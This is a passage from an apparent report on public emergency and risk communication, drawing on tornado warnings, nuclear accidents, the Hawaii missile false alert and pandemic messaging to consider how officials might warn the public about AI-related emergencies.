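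> Northmere Council: After an attack on the waterworks, tap water anywhere in Northmere may make you ill. Do not drink it, cook with it or brush your teeth with it until we say it is safe. Boiling it will not help. Free bottled water will be available at Northmere Leisure Centre from 2 pm today. You can still flush toilets. The next update will be at 6 pm on Radio Northmere, 95.2 FM.

The second alert fits within the 360 characters that American alerts have allowed since 2019. It doesn't mention AI because residents should do the same things whether or not the attackers used it. "Boiling will not help" is worth the space because many people have learned from earlier notices to boil suspect water, which would do nothing about the chemicals here. Naming a radio station gives residents somewhere to confirm the alert if the phone network fails.

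### Words and numbers for uncertainty

Unlike Northmere's council, which knows what has happened, someone warning of a future danger often doesn't know what will happen, and may worry that saying so will reduce the public's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, several thousand people read factual claims about subjects such as immigration. Some saw a single figure, while others saw the figure with a numerical range or with a statement that the true value could be higher or lower.

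People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and the source. Most of the loss came from verbal statements of uncertainty, perhaps because they, unlike numerical ranges, leave readers to guess how large the uncertainty is. The experiments measured trust, not action, and used facts about the present, such as unemployment figures, which have fairly narrow ranges. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost zero to very high, so communicating that uncertainty may reduce trust more.

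A second problem with words is that readers can misjudge the probabilities they stand for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities IPCC sentences conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely." When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the word, people's interpretations moved closer to the official meaning. The pattern was much the same across 17 languages.

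Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a town will lose its water supply tomorrow. They could state it in three ways.

| Wording | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|
| "The water supply is unlikely to fail tomorrow." | Anything from almost no chance to nearly even odds |
| "There is a 20% chance that the water supply will fail tomorrow." | A one-in-five chance, with no sign of how sure the engineers are |
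| "Our best estimate is a 20% chance, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 30%." | About one in five, and how far the estimate might be out |

Official bodies also define probability words differently. The IPCC's scale classes a 20% probability as "unlikely", while British intelligence analysts call it "highly unlikely" and start "unlikely" at 25%. Two agencies could therefore agree on a risk and still seem to contradict each other in public.

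Budescu's results favour giving both the word and the number. A household also needs to know what the number means for its plans, as in "The water supply is unlikely to fail tomorrow (about a 20% chance), but fill a few bottles tonight." A 20% chance justifies filling bottles but not spending the night in a hotel. Many readers who saw only "unlikely" would do neither, though this is an inference, because Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences and did not observe their decisions.

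### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

If a town issues a warning whenever the chance of losing its water reaches 20%, four out of five warnings will be false alarms. Officials fear that the public will then ignore a real one. American tornado warnings are a good test of this, since about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

The most worrying evidence links false alarms to deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. A typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12–29%. The study measured actual casualties rather than people's intentions, but it can't show what the victims did or why. Areas with more false alarms may also differ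 in ways the statistics don't capture.

Surveys of residents are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report having taken protective action. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents said they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more inclined to do so.

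In both studies, people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match their county's record. This makes the simple version of the fable hard to believe, because residents are unlikely to lose patience over a record they don't know. Beliefs about accuracy may still matter. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust had weaker intentions to respond. Missed tornadoes also damaged trust, so an agency can't protect its reputation simply by warning less often.

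Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina households in *Crying Wolf*, after two hurricanes in the same summer had threatened the state and come ashore elsewhere. They found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on decisions to leave for the second storm, even though evacuating is a much greater burden than sheltering in a cellar and false alarms might therefore be expected to matter more. The study examined real decisions, but it covers only two storms, and people might react differently to a fifth or sixth false alarm.

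*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, reports an experiment that controlled the false-alarm rate directly. In a game, people repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using computer advice that was sometimes wrong. Not salting before a freeze brought a large penalty. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, because people then followed the advice more often and made better decisions. The experiment measured what people did, but their decisions in the game could not cause real accidents.

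Stating the probability also changes what counts as a mistake. A council that says there is a 20% chance of the water supply failing isn't wrong just because the taps keep running. Mileti and Sorensen concluded in their 1990 review that false alarms need not weaken later responses if people understand why officials raised the alarm. If officials warned of a cyberattack that never came, they would need to tell residents what they had seen and why they took it seriously.

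## What nuclear emergencies showed about telling the public

Unlike experiments and tornado records, nuclear emergencies can show what happens when a dreaded technology fails and officials themselves don't know how badly. Governments have also investigated these emergencies in unusual detail. Reactors failed at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In Hawaii in 2018, the emergency was a false missile warning.

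### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. State officials depended on the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, for information. That morning the lieutenant governor passed on the company's assurance that everything was under control. By the afternoon he told reporters that the company had given conflicting information.

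Two days later a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, happened to have calculated the same figure for people on the ground outside the plant. They took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised everyone within 10 miles to stay indoors, and later that day advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave. Over the weekend officials contradicted each other about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The bubble contained too little oxygen to explode.

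The advice to leave applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left, or 39% of everyone within 15 miles. That estimate comes from *Three Mile Island Telephone Survey* (1979), a household survey Cynthia Flynn ran for the NRC. Researchers call such unrequested departures a shadow evacuation. Of the households that left, 91% said the situation seemed dangerous and 83% said the information was confusing. They gave these reasons months later, but their answers fit the record of that week. Many who stayed said they were waiting for an order, so the same statements led some people to leave and others to stay.

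President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in *The Need for Change* (1979). It found that the radiation doses were too low to cause a detectable number of cancers, and that the main harm to health was mental stress, most of it short-lived. Neither the company nor the NRC had a specific plan for informing the public. The commission found more reassuring statements than alarming ones in the news coverage, so it did not blame the confusion on sensational reporting. The people who left acted reasonably, because NRC staff had recommended an evacuation and nobody outside the plant could have known that the staff had misread a number.

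### Chernobyl, 1986

The public heard almost nothing after the Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, whereas people at Three Mile Island had heard from too many sources. In Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 about 3 km from the reactor, people spent that Saturday much as usual, and children went to school. Buses evacuated the residents the following afternoon, some 36 hours after the explosion, and officials told them to pack for about three days. The Soviet government made its first public statement on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout.

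The delay mattered most for children who drank milk. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and the iodine passed through their milk into the children's thyroid glands. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people in the affected regions who had been under 18 at the time of the accident, according to the United Nations radiation committee's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2008). Fifteen of them had died. Some of the cancers would have occurred anyway, and screening found others that might have gone unnoticed, but the committee attributed a substantial fraction to the iodine. Prompt advice to stop drinking fresh milk would have prevented many of these cancers. The advice would have cost little money, and parents could have followed it without any technical knowledge.

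After the Chernobyl accident, the Polish government acted quickly despite having little information from Moscow. Officials restricted milk from cows on fresh pasture and began giving out iodine, which fills the thyroid and keeps radioactive iodine out. *Iodide Prophylaxis in Poland After the Chernobyl Reactor Accident* (Janusz Nauman and Jan Wolff, 1993) reports that 10.5 million children and 7 million adults received it, with few serious side effects. The programme shows that millions of people will take an unfamiliar medicine at short notice if the instruction is clear. Poland's lower rate of disease doesn't prove that the programme worked, because the country had much less fallout than the worst-hit Soviet regions.

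Secrecy had also left the plant's own staff uninformed. *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by international nuclear safety advisers, concluded that the operators had not known about serious faults in the reactor's design, although some Soviet specialists had. Long after the accident, people still lacked information they could trust. In 2005, the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the affected governments, called mental health the accident's largest public health problem. It blamed persistent myths about radiation for a "paralysing fatalism" in the region. Witte's model predicts a similar response when people see a serious threat and nothing they can do about it.

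### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. NAIIC, the parliament's independent investigation, found that only 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation at 9.23 that evening. Most people within 10 km learned of the accident from the next order, at 5.44 the following morning. By the end of 12 March officials had widened the zone from 3 km to 10 and then to 20, so some families moved several times, often with only what they had packed for a few days. The tsunami had wrecked communications, and only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked, so even well-prepared officials would have struggled.

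Many Japanese believed that the government had hidden forecasts from SPEEDI, a computer system that predicts how a release of radiation will spread. The power failure had cut off the reactor data that SPEEDI needed. NAIIC judged its output too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones, and thought the public had mistaken a later reconstruction for a forecast made at the time. The cabinet's inquiry disagreed. According to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2012), officials did have forecasts that assumed a standard amount of radiation, and these could have helped residents choose when and in which direction to leave.

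Both inquiries may be right. A forecast based on an assumed release can't show how large a dose a village will receive, so it is a poor basis for an evacuation boundary, but it can still show which way the wind is likely to carry the plume. Some families fled into areas with high radiation, and they might have gone elsewhere if they had been given the forecast and told it was uncertain.

Officials also became more guarded as the accident got worse. On 12 March the nuclear regulator told the press that a core meltdown was possible. The prime minister's office objected that it had not heard this first, and the regulator began clearing its announcements in advance. Two days later one of the regulator's staff played down the possibility. The government repeatedly said that radiation had "no immediate effect" on health. The Investigation Committee pointed out that a listener could take this to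 mean either that there was nothing to worry about or that the harm would come later.

NAIIC reports that 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died in March from complications connected with the evacuation. The figure most often quoted is 2,301 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture related to the earthquake and the evacuation, as of March 2020, which the International House of Japan (2026) gives in its introduction to a ten-year investigation. That total includes deaths from both causes, so it is not the death toll of the nuclear evacuation alone.

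Shuhei Nomura, Stuart Gilmour and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2013). They followed residents of five nursing homes and found that the residents' risk of dying was 2.7 times as high after the accident as before it. The risk varied greatly between homes, and it rose little or not at all where staff had arranged transport and care at the destination. Five homes is a small sample, and the earthquake also disrupted care, but the difference between homes suggests that the danger came largely from moving frail people without a plan.

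Japanese regulators had a chance to make such plans in 2006, when the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, began revising its disaster guidelines to meet international standards. NAIIC found that the safety commission feared new precautions would worry residents whom officials had repeatedly assured that nuclear power was safe. The safety commission did not substantially adopt the standards. Emergency drills left out severe accidents, and NAIIC judged that they had become cosmetic.

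### Hawaii, 2018

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a false alert: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The threat was believable because North Korea had been testing long-range missiles. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill. According to a federal investigation reported by MPR News (2018), the recording he played wrongly included the words "This is not a drill", and an officer who believed them sent the alert.

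State officials knew within minutes that there was no missile. Most of the timeline below comes from the military's evidence in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-879*. The 8.19 entry comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.07 | The agency sends the alert to phones, radio and television |
| 8.10 | The head of the state's military forces confirms with US Pacific Command that there was no launch |
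| 8.13 | The agency stops the alert from going to any more phones |
| 8.19 | A Hawaii congresswoman tweets that it is a false alarm |
| 8.20 | The agency tweets that there is no missile threat |
| 8.24 | The governor passes on the agency's tweet |
| 8.45 | The agency sends a correction to phones, radio and television |

For 25 minutes after the agency's first tweet, people who weren't on social media could still believe that a missile was coming. The agency had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert, and its staff sought federal approval that they did not need. The governor later admitted that he had not known his Twitter password. People could not rely on the phone either. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* relays the federal finding that many emergency calls did not connect and that calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's small staff.

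*"Death was not in the agenda for the day"* (Sarah DeYoung, Jeannette Sutton and colleagues, 2019), a survey of people who lived through Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, reports that most tried to confirm the alert, contacted their families and looked for somewhere to hide. Many did not know what counted as shelter. Cold War civil defence leaflets had tried to teach this, but Hawaii has few basements and had no public fallout shelters by 2018. The sirens stayed silent, but few people recognised this as a sign that the alert might be false. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) explained afterwards that the sirens would sound in a real attack.

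Federal investigators blamed human error and missing safeguards. The preparedness failure was at least as serious. The alert included a source, a hazard and a rudimentary instruction, but residents could not follow the instruction, and the agency had not planned for its most likely mistake.

### Whether the public panics

Nicole McGinnis, an official of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that the Hawaii alert had caused "widespread panic" (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). People were certainly terrified, but disaster sociologists use "panic" more narrowly. The difference matters because officials often cite the risk of panic as a reason for saying nothing.

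In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined panic as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people ignore their social ties and their own interests. He thought it most likely when people feel powerless and alone and believe they may be trapped. In decades of later fieldwork, he and his colleagues rarely found it. People in fires and floods usually looked for their relatives, helped strangers and left in reasonable order.

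The Hawaii missile alert was a hard test of this view because nobody could leave the islands in the few minutes a missile would take to arrive, so people had good reason to feel trapped and powerless. Most of what they did was still purposeful. They ran for buildings, which is sensible if a missile is coming, and called their children, which is what Quarantelli would expect of people whose social ties have held. The departures from Three Mile Island were not panic either, as most families went to stay with relatives or friends.

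In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that researchers should study how officials and other powerful people behave, as well as how the public does. Powerful people may fear that the public will panic, they may cause a panic, or they may panic themselves. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission is a good example of the fear. It withheld a precaution because of how residents might feel about it, and the residents were worse off when the accident came. The paper is mainly a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often officials act this way.

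The evidence against public panic also has limits. Quarantelli's strict definition of panic excludes almost any behaviour with a purpose, so panic will look rare whatever people do. Researchers also rely on what survivors say afterwards, and survivors may describe their actions as more orderly than they were. Most of the fieldwork concerns fires, storms and earthquakes, which people can see, and much less of it covers invisible or unfamiliar dangers.

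Those dangers can also lead sensible people to overwhelm a service together. In 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died. About 112,000 people queued to be checked for radiation, and technicians found contamination on 249, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (1988). The others weren't irrational to come, since they couldn't see or feel whether they were contaminated. Planners who have learned that panic is a myth could still be unprepared for a queue like that. The answer is to tell people who needs to come and to have enough staff, which is easier if the public hears early.

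### What governments built around nuclear plants

After Three Mile Island, the United States stopped relying on advice improvised during an accident. Rules adopted in 1980 set an emergency planning zone with a radius of about 10 miles around each plant. Each year, operators must send people in the zone basic information on how they would hear of an accident, what they might have to do, what radiation is and which local stations to listen to. Many operators print this in a calendar, which a household is more likely to keep than a leaflet. Operators must also be able to alert people in the zone within about 15 minutes of officials deciding to do so, and must rehearse with state and local authorities every two years.

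Chernobyl led to a similar duty in Europe. A 1989 directive required governments to tell people who could be affected by a radiological emergency what protective measures were planned for them and what to do if one happened. Governments had to provide this information without being asked.

Iodine tablets are harder to manage than leaflets because timing matters. The World Health Organization's *Iodine Thyroid Blocking* (2017) recommends taking them within the 24 hours before exposure begins or the 2 hours after. People should therefore have the tablets at home but wait for official word before taking them. The tablets protect only the thyroid, and only against radioactive iodine, so a household that treats them as a general antidote may stay when it should leave.

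Fukushima showed what happens without this arrangement. The Nuclear Safety Commission's advice on iodine tablets was lost between two offices. The town of Miharu, which expected the plume, gave tablets to its residents on 15 March under pharmacists' supervision. The prefecture ordered the town to recall them because Tokyo had issued no instruction, and the town refused. The Investigation Committee declined to criticise Miharu and suggested reconsidering whether local governments could decide to give out tablets themselves and whether tablets should be distributed in advance. Japan now gives them in advance to people living within about 5 km of a plant.

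The method of delivery seems to affect how many people get iodine tablets. In France, residents near plants received a letter inviting them to collect free tablets from a pharmacy, and only about half did so in the campaign that began in 2016. Switzerland posts tablets to everyone within 50 km of a plant. People who receive tablets by post may still not be able to find them ten years later, and no accident in France or Switzerland has tested either system.

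Drills have a similar weakness, because they prepare people only for the accidents planners choose, and the Japanese planners chose mild ones. In most countries officials take part but residents don't, so a successful drill is little evidence that residents have read the calendar.

### The seven-level scale

Governments also wanted a quick way to tell the public how serious an event was. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the state of the plant's barriers against radiation, and how many layers of protection failed. Three Mile Island is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7.

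INES gives journalists and neighbouring countries a common vocabulary, but it served the public badly during its largest test, the Fukushima accident. Japanese regulators rated the accident 4 on 12 March, 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April. France's nuclear safety authority had already rated it 6 on 15 March. The Japanese rating rose from 5 to 7, a hundredfold increase in severity on the scale, because officials had learned how much radiation had already escaped. Many people took the change to mean that the accident was getting worse.

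The top level also covers too much. NAIIC put Fukushima's release at about a sixth of Chernobyl's, measured as the equivalent in iodine, yet headlines reported that the two were equal. The geophysicist David Smythe (2011) proposed an alternative without a ceiling in *An Objective Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale for Quantification of Severe and Catastrophic Events*:

magnitude = log₁₀(20 × R)

Here R is the radioactivity released to the air, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. NAIIC's figure of 900,000 terabecquerels gives Fukushima a magnitude of 7.3, and a release six times as large gives Chernobyl 8.0. These magnitudes distinguish the two accidents, but they reflect only the size of the release, and officials would need weeks to determine R.

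A family in Fukushima could not have used either scale to decide whether to stay indoors, because a level describes the whole event, while the right action depends on where a person is and which way the wind is blowing. A severity scale for AI incidents would have the same limitation.

### What carries over to AI

Planners can prepare people around a nuclear plant because they know where it is, broadly how it would fail and what its neighbours should do. They know these things less clearly for AI. People living next to a data centre are in no greater danger from a misaligned system running inside it than people on another continent, so there is no zone in which to post calendars. Iodine tablets work because reactor accidents release radioactive iodine, which harms the thyroid, and no precaution against AI is so well matched to the danger. There may also be less time to warn people. A radioactive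 plume usually takes hours to reach a town, whereas an attack on software can reach many countries before anyone has identified it.

The organisational lessons apply better to AI. Pennsylvania's officials had to rely on Metropolitan Edison's account of its own accident, and a government would probably depend on an AI developer similarly. It could reduce that dependence by arranging beforehand for independent experts to see the developer's evidence. Any organisation that can send an alert about a cyberattack also needs a prewritten correction and the authority to send it through the same channels. AI makes this more urgent because someone could use it to forge the alert or the correction.

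Shadow evacuation would probably have a counterpart in an AI emergency too. If officials told one bank's customers to withdraw cash because attackers had disabled its systems, customers of other banks would probably withdraw cash as well. Families who left Harrisburg unnecessarily mostly inconvenienced themselves, but enough unnecessary withdrawals could leave cash machines empty for people who needed the money. Officials would have to explain whom the advice did not apply to, and why.

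Protective actions can also do harm, as they did to nursing home residents near Fukushima. Telling hospitals to disconnect their computers during an AI-enabled attack might stop the attack from spreading but leave doctors without patients' records. Whoever gives that order should know beforehand which hospitals can work on paper. Hospitals are less likely to practise doing so if they have been told for years that such an attack can't happen.

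## What pandemics showed about telling the public

The urgent decisions in a reactor accident usually fall within a few days, but a pandemic lasts for months or years. Officials have to advise people while scientists are still learning how the disease spreads, so some of the advice will turn out to be wrong. Anyone who writes public messages about AI will face the same difficulty.

### Speed against accuracy

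The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first published its manual on Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) in 2002, according to CDC's training slides, *CERC Spokesperson*. The updated introduction, CDC's *CERC* (2018), sets out six principles.

| Principle | CDC's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Be first | People often come to prefer the source they heard first |
| Be right | Accuracy makes a speaker credible |
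| Be credible | Officials should stay honest even in a crisis |
| Express empathy | Acknowledging people's suffering and fear builds trust |
| Promote action | Having something useful to do calms people and restores some sense of control |
| Show respect | People who feel vulnerable cooperate more with speakers who respect them |

The first two principles conflict. Waiting for laboratory results gives rumours time to spread, but an official who speaks at once may have to retract the statement. CDC lists both late information and mixed messages among its five pitfalls. It eases the conflict by letting an accurate statement include what officials don't know and what they are doing to find out. For example, an official can truthfully say within an hour that 20 people are ill and that nobody knows why.

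Saying "we don't know yet" works better for facts than for instructions. Parents who need to know tonight whether to send their children to school tomorrow would be left to guess, so officials have to choose the safer action and explain that they may change it. They can also save time without losing accuracy by deciding beforehand who must approve a statement and in what order, as CDC advises. Hawaii's emergency agency had made no such arrangement for withdrawing its missile alert.

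Another CDC checklist, *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, warns against too much reassurance and recommends telling people what to expect. On 25 February 2020, when the United States had few confirmed Covid-19 cases, Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, said that the virus would probably spread and that daily life might change severely. She also said that parents should ask their children's schools about plans for closure, which they could do that afternoon.

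People often want a task like this. When the British government asked for volunteers to help the health service that spring, 500,000 people signed up within 24 hours, according to the Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025).

### Strong advice on moderate evidence

CDC built its principles from psychology, communication research and past emergencies. The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to develop such advice more systematically. For *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017), it commissioned reviews of 12 questions, and a panel of experts turned the findings into recommendations.

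The panel made 13 recommendations and called 12 of them strong, meaning that authorities should follow them in all settings. It rated the evidence as moderate for 12 of the 13. It rated the evidence as very low for the other, that countries should give emergency communication a regular budget, but still called that recommendation strong.

A strong recommendation in this guideline therefore need not rest on strong evidence. The panel also considered harms, costs, fairness and feasibility, and relied on reports from recent outbreaks. This approach is sensible for advice such as avoiding technical language, which costs little and is unlikely to hurt anyone. It is less helpful to an official who must choose between two plausible messages. The reviewers found few studies of how to design messages about uncertainty, and none that followed people over time. They also found no evidence on which tools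 best show whether a message is working.

WHO recommends telling the public explicitly what is known and what is not, giving consistent messages early from several sources, and promoting actions that people can realistically take. Its review illustrates the first point with the 2014 Ebola infections in the United States. Officials initially failed to mention that hospitals had breached infection-control procedures, and scientists didn't explain clearly how the risk differed between groups. The review concludes that these omissions added to public alarm and led people to overestimate their own risk.

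In the guideline, the reviewers associated trust with both admitting uncertainty and avoiding rapid changes in information. These can conflict when scientists are learning quickly about a new disease, because an official who is open about each finding may have to change the advice often.

### The epidemic that did not come

In early 1976 a new influenza virus made 13 soldiers severely ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The virus never spread beyond the base, but the vaccine was associated with about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. Officials suspended the programme in December.

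Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised officials for deciding more than they had to in March, and for presenting the uncertainties in a way that left no room to reconsider. Making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions, so officials could have ordered the doses, announced that they would begin injections if the virus reappeared, and kept the doses in storage when it did not.

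David Sencer, who ran the CDC at the time, and his colleague Donald Millar defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. An epidemic like the one in 1918 would have killed far more people than the vaccine harmed, so the decision wasn't foolish merely because no epidemic came. But the argument is stronger for making the vaccine than for giving it to people before the virus had reappeared.

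Officials also handled coincidences badly. In October three elderly people died after receiving injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and several states halted vaccination, although investigators did not find that the vaccine was to blame. In any large programme, some people will die soon after vaccination by coincidence. If clinics vaccinate a million people from an age group in which 4% die each year, about 110 of them will die within a day of the injection even if the vaccine is harmless. Officials can prepare people for the first reports by explaining this in advance, because the same explanation given afterwards can sound like an excuse.

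### What "pandemic" meant in 2009

On 11 June 2009 WHO declared H1N1 influenza a pandemic, raising its alert to phase 6, the highest. The phases measured only how widely a virus was spreading, and phase 6 required sustained outbreaks in at least two WHO regions, however mild the illness. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said that day that she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, but many people understood "pandemic" to mean mass death. WHO had encouraged this reading on one of its own web pages, which until that May described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

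When most patients recovered quickly, critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some suspected it of helping vaccine manufacturers. An independent committee led by Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme, investigated. Its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence of misconduct, but found that WHO had described pandemics inconsistently and lacked a usable measure of severity. The committee also thought WHO had been wrong to stop its routine press conferences after declaring phase 6, when people most needed to know what the declaration meant. WHO replaced the six phases in 2013.

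Calling the pandemic "mild" would have misled people too. In *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic influenza A H1N1*, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated about 284,500 deaths, roughly 15 times the laboratory-confirmed number. They estimated that 80% of the dead were under 65, whereas ordinary influenza mainly kills older people. A young pregnant woman needed to know that the disease was unusually dangerous for her, and she could not have learned that from either label.

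One word can't convey how far a danger has spread, how badly it affects most people and who is most at risk. The same applies to labels for AI. If a developer calls a model's capabilities "critical", readers could easily think an attack is likely or already under way.

### The reversal on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks would not stop the public from catching the coronavirus, and that health workers needed them. On 3 April CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone in places where keeping a distance was difficult. WHO, which had also advised against masks for healthy people in most settings, changed its guidance in June.

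The main scientific reason for the change of advice was growing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The change was reasonable, but the original message had made it harder to accept. That message combined a fact about supply with a confident claim about effectiveness that the evidence did not support. In March, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out in *Why Telling People They Don't Need Masks Backfired* (2020) that if masks were useless, readers would wonder why doctors needed them so badly.

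Many Americans nevertheless followed the new advice quickly. Kiva Fisher and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated with Cloth Face Covering Use Among Adults*, surveyed about 500 people within days of CDC's announcement. Of those who had left home in the previous week, 62% said they had worn a cloth covering. In a second survey in May, the figure was 76%. These figures are self-reported and don't show how many others stopped trusting CDC. Still, they are evidence that a reversal doesn't make people ignore later advice.

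### From "stay at home" to "stay alert"

The British government began its first lockdown in March 2020 with the slogan "Stay home, protect the NHS [National Health Service], save lives". On 10 May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, replaced it with "Stay alert, control the virus, save lives". In a YouGov poll, 91% of people said they had known what they were supposed to do under the first slogan, but only 30% said so of the second. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept the old wording.

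"Stay alert" was harder to follow than "Stay home" because it described a state of mind rather than an action that people could tell they were doing, and alertness is of little use against something invisible. The slogan was vague partly because the new rules were too complicated for any two-word instruction, since they allowed some people to return to work and everyone to exercise more. The government did better in September with "Hands, face, space", which reminded people to wash their hands, wear a mask and keep their distance.

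A clear instruction can have side effects. In April 2020, visits to emergency departments in England were 57% lower than a year earlier. Fewer accidents and fear of infection explain some of the fall, but the slogan "protect the NHS" may also have persuaded seriously ill people that they shouldn't add to hospitals' workload. A slogan that tells people to stay at home needs a prominent exception for those who should go out.

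### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

CDC told officials in its Covid-19 training slides that rumours do more damage than hard truths (CDC). Vaccination is a hard case for this claim, because the truth about side effects may discourage people from getting a vaccine that would protect them.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that compared vague reassurance with open accounts of a vaccine's good or bad features. More than 13,000 people took part. Half were American and half Danish, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, and the samples were designed to represent each country.

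Being open about neutral and favourable facts increased support for vaccination. Disclosing drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it led to less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's press release says that vagueness lowered acceptance, but the paper's abstract supports only the weaker claim that vagueness did not raise acceptance.

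The experiments measured what people said they would do about a vaccine. Petersen and colleagues expect the extra trust to help authorities later, for example when people need another dose, but that is an inference. The immediate harm is also hard to judge. Someone who learns of a real side effect and hesitates may be making an informed decision, which the National Academies would count as successful communication but a health minister trying to stop an epidemic might not.

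A British trial found less of a conflict. In April 2021, researchers randomly assigned 2,928 adults to read one of three messages, including a persuasive one adapted from the NHS website, according to The Communication Initiative. Readers found messages that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties no less trustworthy than the persuasive one. People who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A campaign most needs to reach these people, though they could trust a message more and still decline the vaccine.

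Preparedness advice has drawbacks. Keeping cash at home helps when card payments fail, but a burglar can steal it. A leaflet that mentions this risk might persuade fewer households to keep cash, but those that did would have less reason to feel misled after a theft.

### What went with compliance

In *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation led by a retired judge, credited the government's "stay home" campaign with helping to get people to comply with the first lockdown. It found that later rules became hard to follow as they grew more complicated and differed between places, and that rule-breaking by politicians and advisers damaged public confidence. It recommended laws and guidance that people can easily understand. The Inquiry relied heavily on documents and testimony, which are better evidence of how officials made decisions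 than of how much a slogan changed behaviour.

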